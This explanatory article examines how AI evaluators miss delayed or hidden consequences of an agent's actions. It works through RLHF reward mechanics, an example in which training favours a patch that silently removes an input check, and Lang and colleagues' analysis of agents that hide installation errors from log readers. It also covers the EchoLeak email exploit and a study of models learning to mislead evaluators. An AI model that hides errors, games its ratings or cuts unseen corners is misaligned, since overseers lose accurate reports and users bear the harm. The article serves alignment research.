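# Unobservable and delayed consequences of AI actions as a problem for evaluators

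## How an AI's work is judged and rewarded

Unobservable and delayed consequences are effects of an AI system's actions that evaluators miss when judging those actions, because the effects happen later, occur where the evaluators do not look, or take a form they do not recognize. The problem affects training as well as supervision, because developers build modern AI systems partly by having them attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the system towards whatever scored well. A score can only reflect what the evaluator knows or expects at the time. If a program works on delivery but leaks customer data eight months later, training on its good score will already have made the system more likely to write similar programs.

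*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes this problem for tasks such as making economic policy. A person might judge a policy by growth over several years, but learning from such feedback is very slow. Developers therefore often use a quicker measure that correlates with what they want, which causes problems when training optimizes the measure heavily. For example, user-reported satisfaction may be a good proxy for long-term benefit to society, but an agent trained to maximize it may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

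The *agent* is the AI system whose actions the *evaluator* judges. The evaluator is the person, team or model whose judgment determines the agent's reward or whether an action is accepted. Other writers call the evaluator a rater, overseer or judge. *Judgment time* is when the evaluator has to score an action or decide whether to approve it.

### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning, a family of training methods, an agent acts, receives a number (the reward) and changes to get more reward. Lambert's (2025) textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat. The agent reads the room temperature and switches a heater on or off. Its reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random, but through trial and error it learns to heat the room when the room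 is cold, without anyone programming that rule.

The thermostat is an easy case because a thermometer measures what the owner cares about. No instrument does this for a legal memo or a piece of software, so an evaluator has to judge them. Let *x* be the input the agent receives and *y* the output it produces. Let U(x, y) be the true value of producing *y* in response to *x*, counting all good and bad consequences, whenever and wherever they occur. If chance affects the outcome, U is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Nobody can measure U when the output is judged, so the evaluator supplies an estimate, B(x, y). Training raises B and never uses U, so the agent improves by the standard of U only to the extent that raising B also raises U.

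For an evaluator's score B to work as a reward, *Informed oversight*, an entry on Arbital, a wiki about mathematics and AI alignment, requires only that B be an efficient estimate of the work's actual value U relative to the agent. This means roughly that the agent cannot predict which way B is wrong. If an evaluator overrates some programs and underrates others in a pattern the agent cannot predict, the agent's best way to get a high B is still to achieve a high U. But if the evaluator reliably overlooks one kind of defect, the agent can gain by producing that defect. According to Arbital, the condition is difficult to meet even when the evaluator is smarter than the agent.

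### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is based on people's judgments. Developers start with a language model that already follows instructions. They show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer each person prefers. They then use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Usually, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is modeled as 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a two-point lead means a probability of about 88 percent. In the last step, the language model answers a new set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that score well. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that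 set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step. The reward model thus applies a limited number of human judgments to any number of new answers, and whatever those judgments left out is missing from its scores too.

RLHF also simplifies the treatment of time. In general reinforcement learning, the agent maximizes a sum of rewards over T steps, and a reward that comes *t* steps later is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Nothing that happens after step T, the horizon, counts. Distant rewards within the horizon can also count for little. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away keeps less than one percent of its weight. Standard RLHF, as Lambert describes it, cuts the horizon to a single step. One prompt and one answer make up an episode, the score covers the whole answer, and the episode includes no later state of the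 world in which anything could go wrong. Developers who train agents on long tasks with tools do use many steps, and often reward success at the task, but those episodes also have a last step.

Developers use language models as well as people to evaluate answers. The models compare answers against a list of written principles or score them against a rubric for the particular prompt. For mathematics and code, developers often rely on automatic checks. Cost explains much of this. Lambert estimates that a single human preference judgment costs about a dollar or more, while a judgment by a strong AI model costs less than a cent.

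Iterated amplification is a proposal for tasks that are too big for one person to judge. The person gets help from several copies of the current model. In an example from OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), someone defending a computer network splits the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways these might interact, then keeps splitting until the questions are as small as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. Copies of the model answer the small questions, the person assembles the answers, and the next model trains on what this team produces. Copies of that model then help the person in the next round. Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five toy algorithmic problems with a hand-written program in the person's place, so their results don't show whether people can split real tasks this way. Their models learned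 by imitating the team's answers, but they suspected that for many important applications developers would learn a reward function from the team and train the next model to maximize it. In that version, the team is the evaluator. The guest post *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, which summarizes Christiano's proposal, likewise describes the combined system as the overseer of the next model. Such a team can notice far more than a person working alone, but it still has to give its verdict at a particular moment and can't observe consequences that appear later.

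### Action, judgment, consequences

The agent first acts, for example by returning an answer, submitting code or placing an order. At judgment time, the evaluator assigns B, and the training method then adjusts the agent. Judgment time may come a fraction of a second after the action if a reward model does the scoring, or days later if a person does. The consequences begin with the action and continue after the adjustment, sometimes for years, and each one raises or lowers U. B can reflect only the consequences that the evaluator has noticed by judgment time or expects.

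Developers can partly choose when an AI's actions are judged. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* distinguishes broad reinforcement learning, which occasionally rewards an AI for how satisfied people are with the eventual consequences of its actions, from narrow reinforcement learning, which frequently rewards it for how reasonable each choice looks to the evaluator. Much of current practice is closer to narrow reinforcement learning, since evaluators can't wait to see the effects of a single answer before judging it.

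### Two patches

An invented example shows the gap between B and U. A company takes customers' payments through its own software and asks an agent to speed up part of the code. The agent can submit one of two patches, or changes to the existing code. The slow patch gives a modest improvement and keeps an input check, a few lines that reject malformed data before it reaches the rest of the system. The fast patch removes the check and runs noticeably faster. Without the check, there is a 10 percent chance that within a year someone sends in hostile data and breaks into the system, a harm of 50 on the scale the evaluator uses to score patches.

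| When | Event | Slow patch | Fast patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The agent submits the patch | Keeps the input check | Drops the input check |
| Day 1 (judgment time) | The evaluator tests and rates it: B | 7 | 9 |
| Day 2 | Training adjusts the agent | Reward of 7 | Reward of 9 |
| Up to a year | Further consequences | None | 10% chance of a loss of 50 |
| | True value: U | 7 | 9 − 5 = 4 |

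The evaluator in this case is competent. The slow patch gets the rating it deserves, and 9 is a fair rating for everything about the fast patch that is visible on day 1. The error comes entirely from one consequence that the evaluator neither sees nor expects. The evaluator could have ranked the two patches correctly without an accurate forecast. The fast patch is better only if the chance of a break-in is below 4 percent, because at 4 percent the expected loss is 50 × 0.04 = 2, which equals the fast patch's lead in the ratings.

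The 4 is also an average, and no single patch is worth that amount. Nine times in ten, nothing goes wrong during the year and the fast patch is worth its full 9. One time in ten, it is worth 9 − 50 = −41.

If training simply selected the action with the highest reward, the agent would submit the fast patch every time, and the company would get 4 where it could have had 7. Actual training moves by degrees. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the model's starting behaviour, and Lambert derives the end point of training under that penalty. With B as the reward, it is

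π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(B(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the model gave to output *y* before training, and π(y | x) is the probability afterwards. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. β is the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β lets training shift the model further toward high-reward outputs. For the two patches, training multiplies the odds of fast against slow by exp((9 − 7)/β). Suppose the agent initially submits each patch half the time.

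| Penalty β | Share of fast patches | Average rating | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 73% | 8.5 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 88% | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 9.0 | 4.1 |

With each step down the table, the ratings improve but the company is worse off. Training on U itself at β = 1 would cut the share of fast patches to about 5 percent and raise the average true value to 6.9. Training on the ratings also affects a model that rarely drops input checks. If only 5 percent of its patches are fast at the outset, the share rises to 28 percent at β = 1 and to 74 percent at β = 0.5. This can happen even if the agent does not know that leaving out the check is dangerous, though it may know, since it wrote the patch.

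The two-patch example makes training on ratings look worse than it usually is, because a real model also starts out writing code that plainly fails, and evaluators catch that. If we add a broken patch, rated 0 and worth 0, and the agent starts by submitting each of the three equally often, the average true value before training is 3.7. As β falls, training first weeds out the broken patches, and the average rises to about 4.9 near β = 3. As β falls further, most of the remaining gain in rating comes from replacing slow patches with fast ones, and the average drops back towards 4. Lambert calls this rise and fall over-optimization, where optimizing a stand-in measure improves results on the real goal for a while and then worsens them. The ratings keep rising throughout, so evaluators can't use them to tell when to stop training.

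## Five ways a consequence escapes the evaluator

The evaluator in the two-patch example missed one consequence, a possible break-in. Evaluators miss consequences for other reasons too, and a method that would reveal one kind often won't reveal another. The table below sorts missed consequences into five cases, with examples of effects a patch might have at the same payments company. A consequence here means a difference between what happens with the action and what would have happened without it.

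| Case | Why the evaluator misses it at judgment time | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed | It has not happened yet | A log file grows daily and fills the disk after four months | Time |
| Out of view | It has happened where the evaluator does not look | The patch doubles the requests to a partner bank and slows the bank's server | Access |
| Unrecognized | The evaluator sees it without realizing what it is | The patch rounds every currency conversion down, which breaks an accounting rule | Understanding |
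| Latent | It happens only if a trigger comes, which may be never | Without the input check, hostile data would let an intruder in | A search for the trigger |
| Statistical | It changes how often something happens, and no single case shows it | Three customers in 100 abandon a payment, where two did before | A comparison group |

Each label applies to a particular evaluator at a particular moment. The slow server is out of view for the payments company but obvious to the bank's engineers.

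Delayed and latent consequences both lie in the future, but waiting is far more useful for detecting delayed ones. After four months, the evaluator can see that the disk is full. The missing input check, by contrast, has a 10 percent chance of causing a break-in each year. Suppose an evaluator thinks a patch is equally likely to have such a flaw or not. After a year without a break-in, the probability of a flaw should fall only from 50 to 47 percent, and it would take 28 such years to bring it below 5 percent. Because the flaw exists from the first day, a tester who sends the system malformed data might find it in an afternoon, but only if the tests include an input that triggers it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, describes a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. A specially crafted email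 could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. An office that received only ordinary mail could have used the assistant for years without noticing the flaw.

In the statistical case, two of the three customers who abandon a payment would have done so anyway, and nobody can tell which two. The company could detect the effect by giving a random half of its customers the old version. With the usual 5 percent chance of a false alarm and 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, it would need about 3,800 customers in each half. An evaluator who scores one patch on one day has no such data.

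*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than physicians and their families to undergo one of seven major operations. Each operation may look justified when a surgeon explains it to the patient. The excess appears only when patients are compared with people who can judge the explanation. The comparison is rough, since physicians' families may also be healthier than average or more wary of surgery.

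### Why one remedy cannot replace another

Dulleck and Kerschbamer begin with the common advice that car owners should ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. A mechanic who has to hand over the part cannot charge for a replacement that never took place, which the two economists call overcharging. But an owner who can't tell a worn part from a sound one still doesn't know whether the car needed the repair, so the mechanic can still overtreat, meaning do an expensive repair where a cheap one would have been enough. Waiting doesn't help either, because, as *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* observes, new brake shoes work just as well when the car didn't need them yet. To detect the unnecessary repair, the owner has to understand brakes or compare many garages.

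A remedy for one case can also push a dishonest seller towards another. Suppose a minor repair costs the garage 50 and sells for 100, while a major repair costs 200 and sells for 300. The car needs only the minor repair. The owner can't see the work and pays only if the car runs afterwards. A cheating garage does the minor repair and bills for the major one, for a profit of 250. If the owner asks for the old parts, the garage can no longer do this, but it can still earn 100 by actually doing the unnecessary major repair, compared with 50 for honest work. The owner still pays 300, and 150 of parts and labour is now wasted as well. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's general point is that overtreatment becomes an issue only where overcharging isn't possible. An evaluator who closes one gap in what they can see should expect an agent to make a similar shift if its reward still depends on the remaining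 gaps.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested such remedies in an experiment with 936 participants acting as buyers and sellers. Each buyer needed either a high-quality or a low-quality service, and only the seller learned which. In some markets, the buyer could verify which service the seller had provided. In others, a liability rule barred the seller from providing too little. In theory, either arrangement alone should produce an efficient market. In the experiment, liability made a crucial difference, while verifiability, which lets buyers see which service they received but not which one they needed, had a minor effect at best.

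Liability's success in the experiment carries over to AI only in part. The experiment's rules enforced liability automatically, but outside the laboratory somebody has to notice an inadequate service before anyone can hold the seller to account. Liability is therefore most useful for failures that eventually become visible, such as a car that still won't start.

### Three hard cases

An agent drafts a plan to reorganize a company's sales department, for the head of sales to accept or reject. The plan closes the department's help desk and saves 200,000 a year. Customers who used to call the help desk now call the support department, which has to hire staff for 300,000. On the day of approval no customer has called support yet, so the cost is delayed. Six months later the cost is in support's budget, which the head of sales never sees, so it is out of view. To find it, the head of sales would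 have to wait and also get access to support's accounts, or else ask the manager of support, who could probably have predicted the calls. For a chief executive who receives both budgets, the cost is only delayed.

The five cases are therefore better understood as obstacles, and several of them can hide the same consequence. Consider a patch that sends an error report to an outside company whenever a payment is interrupted, and includes the customer's card number in the report. This consequence is latent, because it occurs only when a payment is interrupted, and it is also out of view, because the card number ends up on someone else's server. A tester who interrupts payments but watches only the screen sees a correct error message. A colleague who monitors all outgoing traffic while payments go through normally sees nothing suspicious. Only someone who interrupts payments and monitors the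 traffic at the same time would catch the leak.

Other combinations are easier to handle. If the evaluator doesn't know what the deleted input check was for, the loss is latent and unrecognized, and either remedy would be enough. Someone who understands the deleted lines can reject the patch, and so can someone who breaks the program by feeding it enough malformed data.

The hardest of the three is a harm that everyone can see but nobody can trace to its cause. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that a toothache doesn't prove the dentist neglected anything, because a wisdom tooth that was in perfect condition at the last checkup may start to hurt. The patient feels the pain but can't tell whether the dentist's work caused it. If one agent gives the same dental advice to thousands of people, this is the statistical case and a comparison group can settle it. But suppose a company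 reorganizes once, on an agent's advice, and loses several of its best engineers the next year. There is no identical company that didn't reorganize to compare it with. The engineers' stated reasons for leaving may help, but people often leave for several reasons at once. None of the five remedies is sure to work here, and the evaluator may have to score the plan on a forecast that no later outcome can confirm or refute.

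Consequences are even harder to trace when agents work through long tasks. Qi and colleagues note that a minor error early in such a task can cascade into actions with a large impact, and that people increasingly check on agents intermittently rather than continuously. By the time somebody finds the damage, the error that caused it may have happened many steps earlier, when nobody was watching.

### Search, experience and credence goods

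Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) restates Nelson's 1970 distinction between search and experience qualities. Buyers can check search qualities, such as the style of a dress, before they pay. They discover experience qualities, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only afterwards. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, which buyers can't fully judge even after using them. Repairs and medical treatment are standard examples, and Dulleck and colleagues also list software.

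Search qualities correspond to what the evaluator sees and understands at judgment time, and experience qualities to delayed consequences. Credence goods cover most of the other cases but don't distinguish among them. Dulleck and colleagues describe two uses of the term. In one, buyers can tell how well a service worked for them but not whether it was the one they needed, as with the brake shoes. That is the unrecognized case, or the statistical one if it takes a comparison between garages to expose the mechanic. In the other use, buyers know what they want but can't observe whether they got it, as with organic food or tuna caught without harming dolphins. That is the out-of-view case, because the fishing happened at sea and buyers can't tell from the tuna how it was caught. Latent flaws fit none of the classes well. A faulty lock is an experience good for a household that gets burgled and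 close to a credence good for other households with the same lock.

How well a market can keep sellers of credence goods honest depends on what buyers can check. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, sellers have reason to set prices that keep them honest if three conditions hold. Customers must be alike, be in effect committed to having the repair done by whoever made the diagnosis, and be able either to verify the work or to rely on liability. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, model customers who cannot assess what they need before or after the service, and who differ in patience and search costs. They prove that such a market has no equilibrium without fraud. The two results are compatible, since Chiu and Karni's customers fail at least the first condition.

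The comparison with AI fails because sellers aren't trained on buyers' ratings. According to Nelson, buyers control experience qualities mainly by deciding whether to buy the brand again. A tuna company that expects to lose repeat customers if its tuna is bad therefore has a reason to make it edible from the start. Training adjusts an AI agent before anyone has experienced the consequences of its actions, and a bad experience months later has no effect on the agent unless the developers train on it.

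A seller who cheats also has to decide to cheat, and many people don't. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports that people in laboratory credence-goods markets often reach moderate levels of cooperation because they care about more than their own payoff. Training an AI agent on ratings can change whatever plays the role of that concern in the agent. It can also teach the agent to cut corners without deciding to deceive, because the versions that cut them scored higher.

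Experiments with language models as sellers don't yet reproduce this feature. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes simulated markets in which language models played both the expert sellers and the customers. The experimenters varied the objective in the experts' instructions. In the markets where customers could verify the service, no customer approached an expert, whatever the expert's objective. The customers expected fraud, and this expectation was mostly correct, though not for every objective. The sellers' objectives came from a prompt, and the customers' reactions did not retrain the sellers.

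In some respects, a developer can judge an agent's work more easily than a car owner can judge a garage's. Unlike the car owner, the developer can assign the same task a thousand times and compare the results. The developer can also test the agent on a problem with a known answer.

### Shared and one-sided ignorance

The five cases describe what the evaluator doesn't know, and the agent may not know it either. Their ignorance is shared when neither could predict a consequence from what they know, and one-sided when the agent could predict it but the evaluator could not.

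Suppose the slow patch and the fast patch both use an encryption library in which a researcher finds a serious hole two years later. Nobody could have known about the hole, and the loss is the same whichever patch the company chose, so the evaluator's ranking of the two was still right. Any company runs this kind of risk when it hires a competent engineer, and it can prepare with backups and insurance. But if the agent knows what the missing input check was for, the information needed to choose the better patch was available on the first day, and the agent got two more points for disregarding it.

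A danger that neither the evaluator nor the agent knows about can still cause problems, because training favours the fast patch whether or not the agent knows of the danger. The evaluator's ranking of the options stays correct only when the unknown harm is about equal for all of them.

The agent's knowledge affects how far the problem can spread. An agent that doesn't understand the gap in what its evaluator can see can only discover by chance which actions benefit from it, then repeat those and similar ones. Understanding the gap lets an agent find new ways to benefit from it on tasks it has never seen.

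One-sided ignorance also has a possible solution that shared ignorance lacks, because the agent already has the missing information. Arbital considers letting the evaluator see the agent's thought processes along with its action, so that the evaluator can use everything the agent knows. This requires the evaluator to understand something about how the agent's mind is built. When ignorance is shared, reading the agent's thoughts would not help, because they would contain nothing about the harm.

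Whether the agent shares the evaluator's ignorance depends on the case. An agent that has worked inside the bank's system may have seen the server slow down, so ignorance of an out-of-view consequence will often be one-sided. The agent can learn no more from a single abandoned payment than the evaluator can, although a model trained on many payment records may have learned what drives customers away. Ignorance of a delayed consequence can be one-sided or shared. An agent that has read thousands of reports of full disks could predict on the first day that the log file will fill the disk, but neither the agent nor the evaluator can know that the bank will replace its software next spring.

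## What training rewards when the evaluator sees only part

An agent that knows more than its evaluator can sometimes gain reward by controlling what the evaluator sees. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically when RLHF teaches an agent to do this. They study *partial observability*, where the evaluator sees only part of what happened. This is already common, because users who rate a chat assistant's answers don't see most of the web browsing and software tool use behind them.

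### From what happened to what earns reward

While the agent works, the world passes through a sequence of states, *s*. Each state has a reward, and the discounted sum of these rewards is the true return G(s), which corresponds to U in the two-patch example. The agent sees every state, but the evaluator sees only the observations O(s), such as a log file. Different sequences of states can produce the same log.

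The evaluator uses the observations *o* to form a belief b(s | o), which gives a probability to each sequence of states that might have occurred. For instance, if a log mentions no error, the evaluator might think it 70 percent likely that nothing went wrong and 30 percent likely that something suppressed the message. The evaluator values the log at the average return over these possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. The evaluator's choices between two logs follow the same kind of formula as in ordinary RLHF, with these averages as the scores.

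Standard RLHF ignores the belief. It treats each preference as a verdict on what the agent did, when the evaluator was judging what the agent seemed to have done. Even with unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns

G_obs(s) = the sum, over every possible s′, of b(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′),

which is the return the evaluator believes in after seeing the log that *s* leaves. Training then favours the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) with the highest average G_obs. Lang and colleagues call this average J_obs, and the average true return J.

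Their setting counts only what happens during the interaction. *RLHS* (2025) tries to remove this restriction by showing evaluators simulated outcomes. But the same mathematics can also describe delay. The evaluator can't yet observe states that come after the judgment, so their belief about those states is a forecast. In the two-patch example, the evaluator gave no weight to a break-in when forecasting.

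### Installing software for someone who reads the log

In the paper's main example, an agent installs software on a user's computer and the evaluator reads the log. The agent first installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics card, which is worth 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running programs on its graphics cards. CUDA is worth 10 if the installation works and −5 if it fails. The agent can also run the installation so that the computer discards any error messages. A success still appears in the log, but a failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. The evaluator dislikes a hidden failure slightly more than an open one, so a hidden failure is worth −6.

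Suppose the installation works half the time. When the log ends after the drivers, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there or hid a failure. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth 1 − 6 = −5, so the evaluator scores this log at the average, −2. An open failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4, and the evaluator scores it at −4. So whenever the installation fails, the agent scores two points higher if it hides the error. The table compares this case with one where the installation rarely works and the evaluator is much more suspicious of a log that ends after the drivers.

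| Policy | True value J (works 50% of the time) | Believed value J_obs (50% suspicion) | True value J (works 10% of the time) | Believed value J_obs (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Install and show errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Install and hide errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Bold marks the best policy in each column. In the 50 percent case, installing CUDA openly is best for the user, but training favours hiding the errors. With these payoffs, hiding errors looks better than showing them until the evaluator is more than 83 percent sure that a lack of visible errors means a hidden failure. If the loss from a hidden failure were 10 instead of 6, the threshold would drop to 50 percent.

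When the CUDA installation will probably fail, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But a very suspicious evaluator takes silence in the log as a sign of hidden errors, so training favours attempting the installation and leaving any errors visible in the log. If the chance of success is below one third, no level of suspicion leads training to the best policy, because an agent that tries the installation and hides errors leaves the same log as one that stops, except when CUDA works and its log looks much better.

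The evaluator's suspicion is fixed in this calculation. Lang and colleagues note that the problem disappears if the evaluator reasons perfectly and knows the agent's exact policy. If the agent always tries to install CUDA and hides errors, such an evaluator would know that the installation failed whenever the log shows nothing. Evaluators are rarely in this position, partly because the agent's policy changes during training while the reward model keeps applying people's earlier judgments.

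### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define the two failures using measures of how far the evaluator misjudges a policy. The *overestimation error* is the average amount by which the believed return exceeds the true return, counting underestimates as zero. The *underestimation error* is the same in the other direction.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if its overestimation error and J_obs are both higher. Hiding the CUDA errors is an example. The definition doesn't depend on intention, so it applies whether the agent planned the trick or found it by trial and error.

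A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a smaller underestimation error than the reference policy but a lower true return. The agent corrects an unfairly bad impression but loses more than it gains by doing so. The paper gives the example of a PhD student who spends the whole weekly hour with a supervisor describing last week's work in detail, leaving no time to plan the next steps. The agent that attempts a hopeless installation to show that it is hiding nothing makes a similar mistake.

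Suppose the same states always produce the same observations. If RLHF prefers another policy to the truly best one, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the best. For any policy, J_obs − J equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. Switching from the best policy to the one RLHF prefers raises J_obs and lowers J, so this difference grows, which means that overestimation has risen, underestimation has fallen, or both. A rise in overestimation is deceptive inflation because J_obs is also higher, and a fall in underestimation is overjustification because J is also lower.

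In a second example, the agent has installed Python and can either install NumPy, a numerical library, or stop. A normal installation logs only errors, so a success looks the same to the evaluator as not trying. A verbose option also logs successes, but it produces a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. The installation works half the time. Compared with stopping, a success is worth 5 with normal logging and 4 with verbose logging, and a failure is worth −1.

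| Policy | True value | Believed value if the evaluator thinks silence means success 10% of the time | Believed value if 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after Python | 0 | 0.5 | **4.5** |
| Install quietly | **2** | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with the long log | 1.5 | **1.5** | 1.5 |

A distrustful evaluator gets long logs that nobody wants. A trusting evaluator doesn't get NumPy, because the agent gets credit for the installation without attempting it. Lang and colleagues classify the trusting case as both deceptive inflation and overjustification. Overjustification fits poorly here, since the agent isn't trying to prove anything. Its definition applies only because the evaluator slightly undervalues the best policy but doesn't undervalue stopping.

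They also ran standard RLHF on both examples in simulation, with a synthetic evaluator. The learned behaviour changed where the theory predicted, except in four settings of the NumPy example. This confirms the calculations but is not evidence about how people judge.

### Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs

Developers can interpret feedback more accurately if they know what the evaluator saw and believed. The distrustful evaluator in the NumPy example values a silent log at 0.5, so standard RLHF assigns a quiet installation a value of 0.5. A better estimate is possible if the learning method accounts for this evaluator's belief that silence means success only 10 percent of the time. Other logs show that stopping is worth 0, so 0.5 must be a tenth of the value of a quiet success, which is therefore 5. Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four simulated cases where standard RLHF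 had picked the wrong policy, and it led to the best policy in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case did not determine the answer.

When an evaluator sees only part of what an agent does, the feedback may not determine the true reward function, because different reward functions can produce identical feedback. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases equally likely after seeing a success, the feedback reveals only their average value, 10. The true reward function gives 10 to each, but a function that gives 9 to an ordinary success and 11 to a success with errors suppressed fits the feedback just as well. If the installation works half the time, this second function assigns an expected value of 3.5 to hiding errors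 and 3 to showing them, so an agent trained on it hides them. Further comparisons between logs can't rule the second function out.

The *ambiguity*, in the paper's terms, is the set of return functions that some reward function could produce and that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator observes. Adding one of these to the true return doesn't change any of the evaluator's choices. If the only such function is zero everywhere, as in the NumPy example, the feedback determines the true return up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. In that case, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result. If the ambiguity contains any other function, some of the reward functions that fit the feedback can lead to worse behaviour than uncorrected RLHF.

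The correction assumes that an evaluator reading a log assigns a probability to every possible history of the computer, which nobody does. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead assume that people judge features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In an early RLHF experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought that a simulated hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of it, and rewarded the wrong movement. If developers know that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can attribute the reward to grasping.

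The feature version removes the ambiguity if the evaluators' beliefs, across everything they see, cover the combinations of features that can occur. In particular, evaluators must at least sometimes believe they see each harmful feature the agent can produce. If no evaluator ever recognizes a missing input check as a danger, the feedback contains no information about how bad one is, and no correction can recover that information.

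Lang and Forré also propose a way to avoid describing the evaluator's beliefs by hand. Developers give one language model only what the evaluator saw, then fit a simple function that predicts the evaluator's ratings from that model's internal representations. They then apply the same function to a capable model's representations of the full record. This works only if the first model misunderstands the material as the evaluator does, which Lang and Forré call the most speculative part of their proposal. They suggest prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator or using a less capable version from earlier in its training, but they report no experiments.

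*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) objects that belief modelling needs either known correct answers for the particular task or beliefs that developers can measure, which limits its use in open-ended work. The paper instead proposes treating the agent and its monitor as players in a game.

Evaluators' beliefs about the agent matter as well as their beliefs about what happened. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which changing people's beliefs about what the agent could do changed their preferences. Someone might prefer a short, difficult route because they assume the trained agent will follow it perfectly, when a longer route would be better for the agent that training actually produces. Lang and colleagues leave beliefs about the agent's abilities out of their model. They also assume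 that evaluators choose by calculating expected returns, with some random error. They acknowledge that real people don't do this, but expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad as those in their model.

### When hiding information helps the user

A gap in a log doesn't always mean that the agent has learned to deceive. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that shares the user's goals completely. Both receive the same reward, but only the user knows in advance what it depends on, and each may see things the other doesn't. *Observation interference* means choosing an action that gives the user less information than another available action with the same effects.

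An assistant without private information never needs to interfere with what the user observes, provided the user also acts optimally. Suppose a CUDA installation works half the time and logging is off. The user can run an experiment that gains 1 if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the experiment would lose 0.5 on average, so the user skips it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the user can see whether the installation worked and run the experiment only if it did, which gains 0.5 on average. In this game, the assistant therefore does best by revealing errors that an RLHF agent might have learned to hide.

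An assistant with private information can sometimes help a user by hiding part of what the user would otherwise see. Suppose a user asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant can see which ones are compatible with the other software on the machine. If it has no other way to tell the user, the assistant does best to remove the incompatible versions. Each removal interferes with the user's observations by destroying information about what is available, but a user who knows that the assistant always removes incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that the best solution never requires interference if interference is judged by what the user can infer from the assistant's whole policy. They avoid the word "deception" because a user who knows the policy can still form accurate beliefs.

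People's limitations can also make hiding information useful. In another of their examples, a user has to choose between two command options, one worthless and the other worth either 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which option is better. The user picks the better option more reliably when the difference looks larger. With one setting for how error-prone the user is, the average value is about 3.86 with the manual and about 3.93 with the summary. Seeing the exact values makes the user less careful when little is at stake and more careful when the stakes are high, and the value lost in the first case is slightly more than the value gained in the second.

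An assistant may also interfere with what the user sees to learn what the user wants. If it makes a choice between two similar computers look like a choice between a graphics machine and an ordinary one, the user's answer reveals a preference that the assistant can act on later. The assistant no longer has this reason to interfere if the user can freely state the preference.

An evaluator therefore can't treat every omission as a fault, because that would penalize useful summaries. However, the results concern assistants that already have the right goals, and the experiments were simulations without human participants. RLHF on partial observations doesn't ensure that an agent has those goals, and a selective log from a helpful assistant may look the same as one from an agent that learned to inflate its results.

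### Evaluators with three to ten minutes

The best early evidence from human evaluators comes from a study that limited their time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models with RLHF and had people judge the models' answers to 250 questions per task from before and after the training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

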